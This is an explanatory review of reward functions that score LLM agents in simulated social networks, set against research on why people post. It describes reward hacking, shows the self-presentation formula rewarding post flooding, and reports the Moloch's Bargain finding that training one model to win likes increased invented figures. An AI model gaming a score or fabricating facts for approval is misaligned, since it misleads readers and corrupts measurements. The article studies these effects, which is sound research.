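# Behavioural reward functions for simulated social agents

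## Simulated users, reward functions and the platform they act on

A behavioural reward function is a rule that scores a simulated social media user for behaviour associated with a human motive, such as the wish for approval or company. Researchers use these functions in simulations whose users, called agents, are programs built on language models. Each agent reads what the others have written, receives its score for the previous round, and acts to raise that score in the next. In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) defined five such rewards, for social interaction, information seeking, self-presentation, coordination and emotional support. They took these motives from research on why people use social media, and built a small social media platform on which agents pursue the rewards.

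### LLM agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is a program built around such a model. The model reads a description of a situation, chooses an action and writes the message that goes with it, and the program carries out the action. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, define an AI agent more generally as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve certain goals. In their view, complex social behaviour usually appears only once the model has memory, a way to plan and a set of actions to choose from.

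*ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) describes how a single action comes about. The simulation program first assembles a prompt for the model, containing standing instructions, a persona (a description of the character the agent plays), part of the agent's history, the current situation and the required answer format. The model then samples a reply, so the same prompt can yield different replies. Finally, the program tries to extract an action from the reply. If it finds none, or one that the rules forbid, it may ask the model again.

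Small choices in this procedure can have large effects. Downes and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Ye and colleagues kept a persona's content fixed and changed only its layout, from prose to a bullet list or a table. This changed the agents' cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with one model and by about one point with another.

Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents meet in pairs and each picks one of two letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. In the baseline condition, the prompt asked the model to answer as an outside observer of a player, and 35% of runs settled on the letter M. When the prompt addressed the model as the player, all 20 runs settled on M, about three times faster. The payoffs were identical in both conditions, so even in this simple game they did not determine the agents' behaviour on their own.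 Anyone who wants to attribute a result to the reward therefore has to rule out the effect of the prompt's wording. That is often hard to do from published reports, because Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 LLM-agent simulations and found that none fully specified its main call to the model.

### Why researchers simulate social networks

The best-known early simulation of this type is Smallville, a virtual town that Park and colleagues populated with 25 LLM agents in 2023. The agents developed routines, held conversations and organised a Valentine's Day party. Later systems simulated online networks instead of towns and were much larger. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, the social media simulator OASIS, can simulate up to a million agents.

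Much of the interest in simulated users is practical. A company that wants to change its feed normally runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Huang and colleagues object that such a test reveals harm only after real users have suffered it, and that some of the harm may be irreversible. Researchers outside the companies have even fewer options. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that studies that alter a feed through a browser extension need technical skill, infrastructure and consenting users, and that platforms increasingly restrict collaboration and access to their data. The paper proposes comparing candidate changes in simulation first, then testing them with human subjects.

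*Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) simulates a platform where agents, each with its own persona, can post, repost and follow one another. The agents formed echo chambers, a small elite got most of the visibility, and politically extreme agents had disproportionate influence. The study then tested six changes to the platform, including hiding the counts of likes and reposts.

There is also an ethical reason to simulate users. Schneider and colleagues open with a widely condemned experiment in which researchers tested how persuasive AI-written content was on Reddit users who had not consented. They ask whether a "digital twin" could stand in for real users. Policymakers might use one to test rules for removing content, and security analysts might use one to rehearse defences against influence campaigns.

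All these uses depend on agents that respond to a change roughly as people would. If a platform hides its like counts, a person who posts for approval may post less, or differently, while an agent that posts because it was given a talkative persona may carry on as before. To predict the effect of a change, a simulation needs some representation of what users get out of the platform, and personas alone may not provide one.

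### Where the agents' behaviour comes from

One way designers have dealt with this is to set the frequency of each action directly. In the technology forum of *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), the program uses fixed weights to draw two actions from a list of five each turn, and the agent takes one of them or does nothing. Records from a real forum can inform the weights for visible actions such as commenting, but they do not capture people who only read, so the weights for reading and searching are guesses.

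Huang and colleagues train the model instead. Using data from X and Weibo, they first teach it to reproduce what recorded users did, and then to prefer the recorded action over alternatives that the original model had produced. This ties the agent to evidence about real people, but it requires a good deal of data and leaves the user's motive for posting implicit.

Schneider and colleagues justify explicit rewards by claiming that without them "agent behaviors tend to collapse toward purely greedy actions" and lose the variety and goal-directed responsiveness of real social life. In reinforcement learning, a greedy agent always takes the option that looks best at the moment and never tries another to see whether it turns out better later. Schneider and colleagues do not explain what an agent without a reward would be greedy for. Their claim is plausible as a practical observation, but the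 revised version of their paper does not report the obvious test, a run without rewards.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more theoretical case for rewards. Lee and colleagues argue that a population of agents counts as a society only if each member has its own objectives, which it can pursue even against the interests of the others or of the system. Members can have the same kind of objective, as when traders each seek their own profit. Lee and colleagues find that existing social simulations do not meet this standard. The agents in Smallville and in a successor with 10,000 agents shared cooperative goals. A score that the program computes separately for each agent would partly meet the requirement for individual objectives.

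Lee and colleagues want to study societies of AI agents for their own sake, so almost any objective is suitable. A digital twin of human users needs an objective that resembles something people pursue.

### Rewards, proxies and reward hacking

A call centre illustrates four terms used in discussing these scores. The owner wants callers to have their problems solved. That is hard to measure, so the owner pays employees a bonus for every call they finish. The bonus rule is a **reward function**, which turns what happened during a shift into a number that the employee has reason to increase. The count of finished calls is a **proxy**, a measurable quantity used in place of what the owner cares about. On a simulated platform, the employee is an **agent** and the shift is a **round**.

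Under this rule, an employee earns the most by hanging up on every caller immediately. The rule is therefore a **misspecified reward**, one that gives its highest scores to behaviour its designer did not intend. An employee who hangs up on callers and collects the bonus is **reward hacking**, which means raising the score without doing what it was supposed to measure.

A rule can be misspecified even if nobody exploits it. The employees may be too conscientious to hang up, or the idea may not occur to them. The same is true of LLM agents, which have learned much of ordinary human conduct from their training text and may never find the highest-scoring behaviour. Analysing a formula can therefore show what it rewards, but researchers need an experiment to find out how agents respond to it.

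Reward hacking in a simulation gives the researcher a false measurement, because the agents' behaviour reflects the scoring rule instead of human motives. It is not always easy to identify, since people also pursue proxies. Many human users seek likes, and an agent that does so may be imitating them accurately. The imitation becomes inaccurate when the agent seeks likes in ways that people would not, for example by repeating one successful post in every round.

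### One round on the platform

Before a run begins, a language model acting as planner creates the users. It infers each user's role, description, stance on the chosen topic and communication style from real online discussions of that topic. Schneider and colleagues leave out age, sex, race and education because users of largely anonymous platforms rarely reveal them.

Each persona has three layers. The first is personality, described using the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. A highly extraverted agent should talk more and use more emoji, and a disagreeable one should contradict and criticise. The agents answer a short personality questionnaire before the run to check that they differ as intended. The second layer is the task, meaning the motive or mix of motives that determines how the agent scores.

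The third layer is memory, which has three kinds. Conversation memory records all the agent's earlier interactions. Relationship memory holds information about the other agents it has dealt with, and opinion memory condenses a conversation into a single entry stating a stance or belief. Together they let an exchange affect what the agent does many rounds later.

The agents start with no connections to or information about each other, so each must publish a post in the first round. From the second round on, an agent can post publicly, comment on someone's post, send a direct message to one user, or do nothing.

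At the start of each round, the agent receives all public content from the previous round, the direct messages addressed to it, and its latest reward. It then plans exactly N actions, where N is the same for every agent. "Nothing" counts as an action, so an agent stays silent for a whole round only by choosing it N times. The plan must also specify details such as which post to comment on or which user to write to. If the plan breaks the rules, the program prompts the agent for a new one, up to three times. In some runs, before the agent plans, a second call to a language model acts as a coach and supplies tips on raising the score.

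Next, the agent carries out the plan. The model writes the text of each post, comment or message, and the program stores the completed actions in the agent's memory. Every agent follows the same procedure.

The agents then vote. Each agent considers every public post and comment in turn and can like it, dislike it or pass over it, based on its personality and its past relations with the writer. Direct messages receive no votes. Voting does not use up any of an agent's N actions. Human users rate only a fraction of what they could see, which is one way likes on a real platform differ from likes on this one.

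The program stores a tie strength from 0 to 1 for each ordered pair of agents. At the end of the round, it updates this number based on how the two agents just interacted. The new rewards then feed into the next round of planning.

Schneider and colleagues ran this cycle with 30 agents discussing climate change for 15 rounds, with three actions per agent per round. This makes 1,350 actions per run, counting choices to do nothing. They call the scale conservative and acknowledge that they repeated the runs only a limited number of times. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, because of limits on how many requests they could send. Current models are far more capable and may pursue the same scores quite differently. In the persona experiment by Ye and colleagues, one model reacted strongly to a change of layout and another hardly at all, which is a reason not to assume that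 results carry over between models.

Schneider and colleagues published the first version of their paper in October 2025 and an undated revision later. The formulas for several rewards differ between the two, so the sections below say which version each formula comes from. Any arithmetic on the formulas was done for this reference and is not a result from the paper.

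## What is known about why people use social media

Schneider and colleagues base their rewards on uses and gratifications theory, which comes from research on mass communication. Its premise is that several media compete to meet people's needs, and that people pick the medium that meets those needs best. A gratification is what a person gets from that choice, such as company, news or relief from boredom. Researchers often study gratifications by asking people why they watch television or go online, sorting the answers into types, and turning the types into questionnaires.

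### Ten gratifications from 25 interviews

Schneider and colleagues cite only one study of the motives themselves, *Why people use social media* (Whiting and Williams, 2013). Whiting and Williams interviewed 25 people aged 18 to 56 about why they and their friends used social media, what they enjoyed about it and how often they used it. Before sorting the answers, Whiting and Williams had drawn up a list of seven gratifications from four older frameworks, one for television and three for the internet. The answers led them to add three more, for a total of ten: expressing opinions, sharing information about oneself, and watching what others do.

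The table below lists these ten beside the five rewards. In outline, an agent earns the social interaction reward by sending and receiving comments and direct messages, and the information-seeking reward when its feed contains new and varied topics. It earns the self-presentation reward by posting and collecting likes. It earns the coordination reward when other agents mention it and when it answers direct messages, and the emotional support reward when it receives friendly comments and messages. The last column is an interpretation, since Whiting and Williams were writing for marketers and were not considering simulation.

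| Gratification | Share of interviewees | What they described | Nearest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 88% | Keeping in touch with family and friends, meeting new people | Social interaction |
| Information seeking | 80% | Finding bargains, events and instructions | Information seeking |
| Passing time | 76% | Filling idle moments at work or in class | None |
| Entertainment | 64% | Games, music, videos, jokes | None |
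| Relaxation | 60% | Escaping from daily stress | None |
| Expressing opinions | 56% | Commenting, criticising, venting | Self-presentation, in part |
| Communicatory utility | 56% | Finding things to talk about with friends | None |
| Convenience | 52% | Reaching many people at any time | None |
| Information sharing | 40% | Posting updates and pictures, promoting a business | Self-presentation, in part |
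| Watching others | 32% or 20% | Following what others do, often without their knowledge | None |

The paper gives the figure for watching others as 32% in its results and 20% in its conclusions. Either could be the misprint, since both correspond to a whole number of the 25 interviewees (eight and five).

The other percentages also need some caution. Even if the interviewees had been a random sample, a figure of 56% would be consistent with about 37% to 73% in the wider population. The percentages also measure how many people mentioned a motive, not how much it matters to them. For someone who mentions both friends and boredom, boredom may account for nine tenths of their time online. The percentages therefore don't show a designer how much weight to give each motive in an agent's total score.

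Social interaction and information seeking each have the same name as a reward. Expressing opinions and sharing information only loosely match self-presentation. For example, some interviewees liked to give their opinions anonymously, which does little for their image.

Schneider and colleagues give no reward for passing time, entertainment or relaxation, although each came up in at least 15 of the 25 interviews and they themselves name entertainment as one of the main drivers of social media use. They may have left these out because a program can count likes and messages but has no obvious way to measure whether an agent enjoyed a joke, and a language model has no idle time to fill. The omission still affects which kinds of user the simulation can represent, because much of what interviewees described under these three headings, such as watching videos, reading comments and looking through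 profiles, produces no post or message.

### Evidence for the other three motives

The ten gratifications do not include self-presentation, coordination or emotional support, and Schneider and colleagues cite no study when they define these rewards. They cite research on reciprocity and on social relationships and health only to justify how the program updates tie strength.

Self-presentation is the easiest of the three to defend. In 1959 the sociologist Erving Goffman compared social interaction to theatre, with people playing roles before an audience. Nadkarni and Hofmann later applied a similar idea to Facebook, tracing its use to the needs to belong and to present oneself. *Adolescents' perceptions of using likes, comments, and other reactions*, an interview-based study, supports the link between self-presentation and likes. Adolescents treated the number of likes on a post as a sign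 of whether their peers had accepted or rejected the version of themselves they had shared. Older adolescents were more aware of this, while younger ones talked more about enjoying the platform.

The emotional motive also has some support. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, list affiliation and relief from loneliness among the goals that lead people to start using social media. Friendly messages may serve those goals, but so may belonging to a group or regularly exchanging jokes. A score for friendly tone therefore covers only some of the ways people may meet them.

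Coordination is harder to classify because it describes a pattern of behaviour more than a motive. People may answer a direct message out of affection, politeness or the hope of a favour. They may welcome a public mention because it brings attention, in which case the motive belongs under self-presentation.

Other designers have started from different theories of motivation. For *AgentSense*, Mou, Liang and colleagues (2025) built 1,225 social scenarios from film and television scripts and gave each character goals, such as persuading a colleague to stay at the company. To check that the goals covered a wide range, they used Clayton Alderfer's 1969 existence-relatedness-growth theory, which divides human needs into material needs, relations with other people, and personal development. Within this scheme they distinguished eight types of goal: acquiring information, providing information,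 identity recognition, building relationships, maintaining relationships, competition, cooperation and resolving conflict.

Each agent reads its goals in the prompt and then talks with the other characters, usually for up to 15 turns. These goals differ from rewards because the agent receives no score during the conversation. Afterwards, the agent, its conversation partners and separate judge models each assess whether it achieved its goals. Mou and colleagues found that the agent models, which included GPT-4o, did best on relationships and cooperation. They did worst on competition and resolving conflict, where they also tended to overrate their own success.

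None of the five rewards corresponds to competition or conflict. This is a noticeable gap because the platform's agents discuss climate change, and many people go online to win arguments about it. Mou and colleagues' results suggest that adding such a reward would not be enough, at least with models of that generation, because the agents may be poor at competitive or confrontational behaviour.

### Whether people post for likes

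Interviews record what people say about their motives. To find out whether people also adjust their behaviour to feedback, researchers have used records of posts and likes. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over one million posts by 4,168 users. Of these users, 2,039 were on Instagram, and the rest posted pictures on three forums, which covered men's fashion (543 users), women's fashion (773) and gardening (813).

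The model comes from experiments with Skinner boxes, in which an animal presses a lever to get food. Animals press faster when food has been arriving at a higher rate, since every pause then costs them more. Lindström and colleagues treat a post as a press of the lever and a like as food. The decision they model is how long a user waits before posting again. If the wait is t, the net reward is

likes received − C / t − A × t

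The term C / t is the effort cost. C is the effort of taking and uploading a picture, and dividing it by t makes the term larger when posts follow each other quickly. The term A × t is the opportunity cost of waiting. A is the average net reward the user has come to expect per unit of time, so the user forgoes more likes by waiting longer.

If the number of likes per post does not depend on the wait, t, the sum of the two costs is smallest when t equals the square root of C / A. If C is 16 and t is in days, a user with an average reward of 1 does best to post every four days, and a user with an average reward of 4 every two days. More likes therefore shorten the wait but never eliminate it, because the effort cost rises as the wait gets shorter.

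The modelled user approaches the best interval by trial and error rather than by solving this equation. The waits vary at random around a current average. If a wait longer than the last one brings a disappointing net reward, the average falls; if it brings a good one, the average rises. A learning rate, which the researchers estimate separately for each user, determines how far each result shifts the average.

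Lindström and colleagues compared this model with one in which every user posts at a fixed average rate, regardless of the likes they receive. The learning model has three adjustable numbers per user and the fixed-rate model has one, so the comparison penalised the learning model for its extra flexibility. The learning model still described about 70% of the Instagram users better, and it also did better on all three forums. Instagram users waited roughly eight hours less between posts, a drop of about 18%, when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was between 8% and 18%.

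Lindström and colleagues grouped users by their estimated parameters and found four types, one of which hardly responded to likes. People with many Instagram followers seemed to get less out of each additional like.

Records of this kind cannot fully separate the effect of likes from other changes in a user's life. Someone who takes up photography seriously may post more often and also get more likes for better pictures. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the researchers set the number. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, with the order varied between participants. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. Because the researchers controlled the likes,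 the likes must have caused this difference, but the effect is small, and 25 minutes among strangers is very different from years among friends.

All these results concern approval, and the effects of disapproval are less clear. Lindström and colleagues mention an earlier study in which users whose posts received negative ratings later wrote worse posts, whereas learning theory would predict better ones. A reward that subtracts dislikes from likes assumes that the two have opposite effects on people, which may not be true.

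### Habit

Comparing the learning model with a fixed posting rate is a weak test, because a fixed rate will poorly fit anyone whose activity changes over the years, whatever the reason. Later researchers have therefore compared reward learning with habit, in which a person repeats an action because a familiar situation triggers it, whether or not the action is still rewarded.

Anderson and Wood reanalysed the Instagram data behind the 2021 study. They found that likes sped up the next post mainly among people who posted infrequently, and had little effect on frequent posters. They also noted that the data record how many likes a post eventually received but not when, so some likes may have arrived too late to have prompted the next post.

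To record the order of events, Anderson and Wood tracked 121 Facebook users for a week. Assistants checked the accounts roughly every 15 minutes between 8 am and 11 pm and noted new reactions. People with weak posting habits posted again sooner after a post that drew more positive reactions, while people with strong habits posted at their usual pace regardless of the reactions they got.

In a questionnaire, habitual posters said that feedback mattered to them at least as much as it did to other posters, and they were at least as likely to predict that positive feedback would make them post more. They were wrong about themselves, which is a problem for any theory of motivation that relies on interviews.

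Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, combined two explanations, reward learning and habit, in one model and fitted it to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The learning part shortens the wait between posts when the user expects more likes. The habit part repeats the user's recent average wait, regardless of likes. A habit weight between 0 and 1 determines how much each part contributes to the next wait.

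The combined model fitted better than learning or habit alone, and better than the 2021 model. Turner and colleagues developed their analysis on 1,138 of the users, registered the plan publicly, and then repeated the analysis on the remaining 1,558, which makes it less likely that they chose the model to suit the data. Frequent posters had higher habit weights, in line with Anderson and Wood's findings. Younger users and women had somewhat lower habit weights, meaning that likes influenced them more.

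Björn Lindström also worked on a later study, *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024), which applied the original model to 16,613 Instagram users. It estimated that adolescents had an average learning rate 44% higher than adults. Individuals varied far more than the two averages did, so little can be inferred about any particular teenager. The model is also not very good at measuring individuals. When da Silva Pinho and colleagues generated artificial users with known learning rates and tried to recover those rates from the posts, the true and estimated values had a correlation of only 0.18, although the test did recover the difference between the two groups.

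Da Silva Pinho and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 194 people posted memes and then saw their likes fall sharply. Adolescents' mood dropped more than adults' did. The researchers report no difference in posting speed, but the statistic they give tests whether the two age groups responded differently to the change, not whether losing likes slowed people down overall. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier experiment.

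There is fairly good evidence that likes influence when people post. It comes from several platforms, and one experiment suggests that the influence is causal. But the influence is modest, and weakest among the people who post most.

### From human motives to a score

Neither the interviews nor the posting records establish that people maximise a score. The interviewees who went online for company did not say they tried to send as many messages as possible. The Instagram users who posted sooner after a run of likes were responding to approval, but they may have had several other reasons to post, as Lindström and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that maximises a score may behave in ways that appear in neither source.

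If a platform hid its like counts, simulated agents that post to earn likes might all post less. Findings on habit suggest that, among people, occasional posters would react most and frequent posters least. Frequent posters write a large share of what everyone reads, so a simulation without habit could overstate the effect on the platform as a whole.

The human studies also cover a narrower decision than the one the agents face. Lindström and colleagues and Turner and colleagues both modelled the time between posts but not their content. A simulated agent takes a fixed number of actions per round, so it can change how often it posts only by trading posts against other actions, and many of its decisions are about what to write and to whom. We can infer little about those choices from the evidence that people learn from likes.

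Finally, the human models contain an effort cost, and the simulated rewards have none. Turner and colleagues point out that without one, a person would have no reason not to post infinitely fast. The platform's limit of three actions per round prevents that, but it doesn't give agents a reason to post less. A person who stops getting likes may decide that posting is no longer worth the effort. An agent saves nothing by staying silent, so it can go on posting to an audience that ignores it. Posting does use up an action, but that matters only if the agent could have earned more with a comment or a message. Subtracting a small amount from the score for every action other than "nothing" would give agents a reason to stop, though the designer would have to decide how much to subtract.

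## Rewarding self-presentation: posts and likes

Schneider and colleagues describe self-presentation as sharing content "to express identity, gain visibility, and seek validation through social feedback". Their reward for this motive has two parts. The first represents the wish to share and is the proportion of an agent's actions in a round that are posts. The second represents the wish for approval and depends on the likes and dislikes those posts receive. A trade-off parameter, β, sets the balance between them, from β = 0, where only posting counts, to β = 1, where only likes and dislikes count. Comments earn nothing in either part, even if other agents like them.

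### Two versions of the formula

In the first version of the paper, the reward is

(1 − β) × posts / N + β × (likes − dislikes) / ((V − 1) × N)

where N is the number of actions per round and V is the number of agents. The divisor in the feedback half is the largest number of likes an agent could collect. It would reach this number by spending every action on a post and having every other agent like each one.

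This version can produce negative scores. If β is 0.75 and an agent spends all its actions on posts that everyone dislikes, its score is 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5. That is awkward for a reward that the program may add to others, such as social interaction, which run from 0 to 1. The revision avoids the problem:

(1 − β) × posts / N + β × (1 + tanh(x)) / 2

Here x is the average number of net likes per post, divided by V − 1. It is 1 if every other agent likes every post and −1 if every other agent dislikes every post.

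The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Designers normally use it to limit very large inputs, but x already lies between −1 and 1, so here it mainly narrows the range. The feedback half runs from about 0.12 to about 0.88. An agent that posts nothing gets 0.5, the same as an agent whose posts everybody ignores.

The revision also uses the average number of likes per post instead of the total, so a second popular post with exactly as many likes as the first leaves the feedback half unchanged instead of raising it.

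### Why flooding pays

The table shows what an agent with no other motive would score on a platform with 30 agents and three actions per round when β = 0.5.

| What the agent does in the round | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| No posts | 0 | 0.25 |
| One post, no votes | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| One post, 15 likes | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| One post, 29 likes | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| One post with 29 likes, two with no votes | 0.67 | 0.83 |
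| Three posts, no votes | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Three posts, 29 dislikes each | 0 | 0.56 |
| Three posts, 29 likes each | 1 | 0.94 |

Both versions reward flooding, meaning spending every action on a post regardless of its content. Two extra posts add two thirds to the posting half, while under the revision, going from no votes to unanimous approval adds only 0.38 to the feedback half. Three posts that nobody votes on therefore score higher than one post that all 29 other agents like, unless β exceeds about 0.64. The threshold was about 0.67 under the first version, so the revision hardly changed it. Replacing tanh(x) with x would lower it to 0.57.

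An agent that publishes one post everyone likes can raise its score from 0.61 to 0.83 by adding two posts that everyone ignores. The extra posts lower its average number of likes, but the increase in the posting half of the score more than makes up for that.

When Schneider and colleagues corrected the range, they also weakened the penalty for unpopular posts. Three posts that everyone dislikes score 0 under the first version, the same as silence. Under the revision they score 0.56, more than twice as much as silence and slightly more than one post that half the platform likes. The three posts score lower than silence once β exceeds 0.5 under the first version, but only once it exceeds about 0.72 under the revision.

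Even the weaker penalty may rarely apply, because LLM agents seldom vote against anything. The best evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style network opened in January 2026 where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 99.1% of posts there received no downvotes. The number of downvotes was 0.6% of the number of upvotes, whereas on Reddit downvotes typically make up 10–20% of all votes. Dislikes may be more common on Schneider and colleagues' platform, where the program prompts each agent for a verdict on every item and some agents have disagreeable personalities.

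It is unclear whether the agents in Schneider and colleagues' study flooded the simulation with posts. Scores generally rose over the rounds, and the researchers comment that agents can partly control the self-presentation reward through their own posts. However, they do not separate the effect of more posts from that of better-liked ones, and either could raise the score. When self-presentation has a large weight, the planning prompt also tells the agent to include at least one post and end it with a clear question, so some agents may have posted because they were following the prompt rather than responding to the score.

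Flooding has occurred on Moltbook, though likes had little to do with it. Some agents there used a token system called mbc-20, in which an agent mints tokens by publishing a post in a fixed machine-readable format. In *MoltNet*, a dataset covering 148,000 Moltbook agents in the network's first month, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 356,389 such posts on 9 February alone, or 96% of that day's posts. Agents in other communities complained that minting spam had replaced conversation. The episode shows how quickly a feed can fill up when posting is rewarded regardless of content, but not that agents discover flooding on their own, since human owners may well have told them to mint.

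### What the score leaves out of the human motive

People usually post online with a particular audience in mind. A post for colleagues differs from one for old school friends, and a compliment from someone the writer admires may matter more than twenty likes from strangers. The reward counts every like equally, so the best post is the one that the most agents will like. Every agent also sees every post, so an agent cannot present itself differently to different groups in public. It could do so in direct messages, but those earn no self-presentation reward.

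The formula doesn't compare a post with the agent's persona or its earlier posts. An agent that argues for a carbon tax in one round and against it in the next loses no reward if both posts are popular. The persona in the prompt and the agent's memory of its opinions may keep it consistent, but the reward works against that consistency whenever a different opinion would get more likes.

The reward also omits fear of embarrassment. Only net likes count, so a post with 14 likes and 14 dislikes earns the same as a post that nobody noticed, though a person would hardly feel the same about starting a quarrel as about being ignored. Embarrassment also affects people before they post, when they tone down a remark or decide to keep quiet. With β at 0.5, the revised formula gives an agent almost no reason to hesitate, because a single post earns more than silence unless at least 24 of the 29 other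 agents dislike it.

Rewarding agents for posting is partly realistic, since some people presumably enjoy expressing their opinions whatever the response. But the formula makes this enjoyment proportional to the number of posts, so a third post in the same round is worth as much as the first.

### Training a model to win likes

An agent can raise the posting half of its reward on its own, but it can raise the feedback half only by writing what its audience likes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to do this in sales pitches, election campaigns and social media, and measured what else changed in the models' writing.

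For social media, El and Zou gave the model a news article and told it to write the post that would get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. The model wrote its reasoning first, then the post. For each article, they generated two posts and showed them to 20 simulated users, all played by GPT-4o mini. Each user had a persona from a dataset of character profiles, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and picked the post it would like.

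El and Zou used these choices to train the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained it to reproduce only the winning post and the reasoning that led to it. The second method, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each simulated user had said about the two posts. Both methods change the model's parameters, whereas Schneider and colleagues' agents only read their scores in a prompt.

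El and Zou trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 articles and tested them on 1,024 others. Trained and untrained versions competed for the simulated users' likes, so a score of 50% means no improvement. To look for disinformation, they had GPT-4o check each post for numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the article. The table gives the results for text feedback.

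| Model | Share of contests won after training | Posts with invented figures, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The abstract reports a 7.5% engagement boost with 188.6% more disinformation in the social media experiment. Both figures come from the Qwen row, but they are on different scales. The engagement figure is a gain of 7.5 percentage points over an even contest, while the disinformation figure is a relative increase from a small base, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In percentage points, disinformation rose by 3.1, which is still substantial and unlikely to be due to chance.

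The headline also leaves out Llama, which won more likes after training and invented fewer figures. Rejection fine-tuning had the same effect on Llama. Even after training, Qwen invented figures less often than Llama did at any stage. Competition for likes increased fabrication in one of the two models, and its effect on a third is hard to predict from these results.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience, describing the simulated users by age, sex, education level, income and place of residence instead of by a biography. Qwen's rate of invented figures rose by 77% with text feedback but fell by 12% with rejection fine-tuning. Llama's fell with both methods. The untrained Qwen, whose prompt contained nothing about the audience, had a rate of 2.70% in this experiment and 1.66% in the first. Since the rate can differ by a percentage point without any training, the smaller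 changes are weak evidence that training had an effect.

The disinformation check catches invented numbers but misses other false statements. It also counts posts with invented numbers, not the proportion of figures that are wrong. In one example, an article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no death toll, the model trained with rejection fine-tuning gave the correct one, and the model trained with text feedback gave 80. If training led Qwen to include more figures, some of the additional errors may have come from that rather than from a greater tendency to invent figures.

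The simulated users saw only the two posts and never the article, so they could not check a figure. A precise death toll might make a post more vivid, and a wrong one carried no risk. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. They tested one result from the sales setting on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they ran no such test for social media posts.

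The voters on Schneider and colleagues' platform are in much the same position, because they have no source to check a post against. If the agents writing the posts became good at winning likes, they could make false claims without being penalised. It is unclear whether current models would do this, since the models El and Zou trained are far smaller than today's leading ones.

### Whether approval changes what people and agents write

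The experiments with Instagram users and meme posters described earlier concern when people post. There is less evidence on whether approval changes what they post, which is the more important question for a reward based on likes.

Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, compared Reddit users who had received positive feedback with similar users who had not, using 11 million posts from four months. Those who had received it posted about 2% more per day, and their later posts scored 57% higher. They also had 2% fewer posts removed per day, which suggests that they kept closer to their communities' rules. But matching cannot rule out every other difference between the groups. The higher scores also don't show what changed in the writing, since users may have learned what their community likes or may have become better known.

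An experiment can address the first of these problems. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to be either humans or bots. The accompanying message praised the recipient's logical argument, emotional sensitivity or moral integrity, or explained that the award came from a random draw. If approval steers content, people praised for their logic should then argue more logically. The awards did encourage direct communication between users, but Oda and colleagues conclude that online users may be fairly resilient to such simple manipulation overall. A single award differs from years of likes, so this doesn't rule out slower learning.

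For LLM agents, two studies of Moltbook reached opposite conclusions. Feng and colleagues compared each agent's activity before and after its most upvoted post. Among agents with the highest karma (the network's running total of approval), about 60% of posts came after the most upvoted one, compared with about 35% among agents in the middle of the ranking. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that agents respond strongly to social rewards.

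Some of this pattern would appear even if agents ignored their votes. By chance, an average of 25% of an agent's posts will come after its most popular one if it has written two posts, and 45% if it has written ten. Agents with little karma tend to have written few posts, so one would expect their share to be lower.

Feng and colleagues also measured how closely each agent's posts resembled its stated persona. For 71% of the 9,214 agents they examined, the resemblance was weaker after the agent's most popular post than before it. Popularity may not be the cause, because their data show the resemblance fading over time anyway, and they had no comparison group of agents without a popular post. The minting posts could also explain the drop, since they made up 57% of the dataset and have nothing to do with most personas. Feng and colleagues do not mention removing them from this analysis.

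Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used a better test in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and took the top and bottom 30% of each group by score. They then checked whether the next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular posts than to the unpopular ones. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with randomly shuffled scores. The real and shuffled results overlapped almost completely, and a second test based on word patterns gave the same result.

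Li and colleagues conclude that agents don't change their behaviour in response to feedback. Their result is more convincing than the drift result because it has a proper baseline, but the effect they were looking for may have been small. According to *Form Without Function*, over half of Moltbook's posts get no upvotes, so the "best" and "worst" posts in a group of ten may often have had nearly the same score.

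A third account suggests why likes might seem to shape agents' writing even if they don't. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) notes that developers train language models on human ratings, which favour agreeable and cooperative text. Agents therefore produce agreeable posts from the start, and these attract upvotes. The paper argues that agents then drift further towards seeking approval, but even without that drift, the network would be full of well-liked, agreeable posts.

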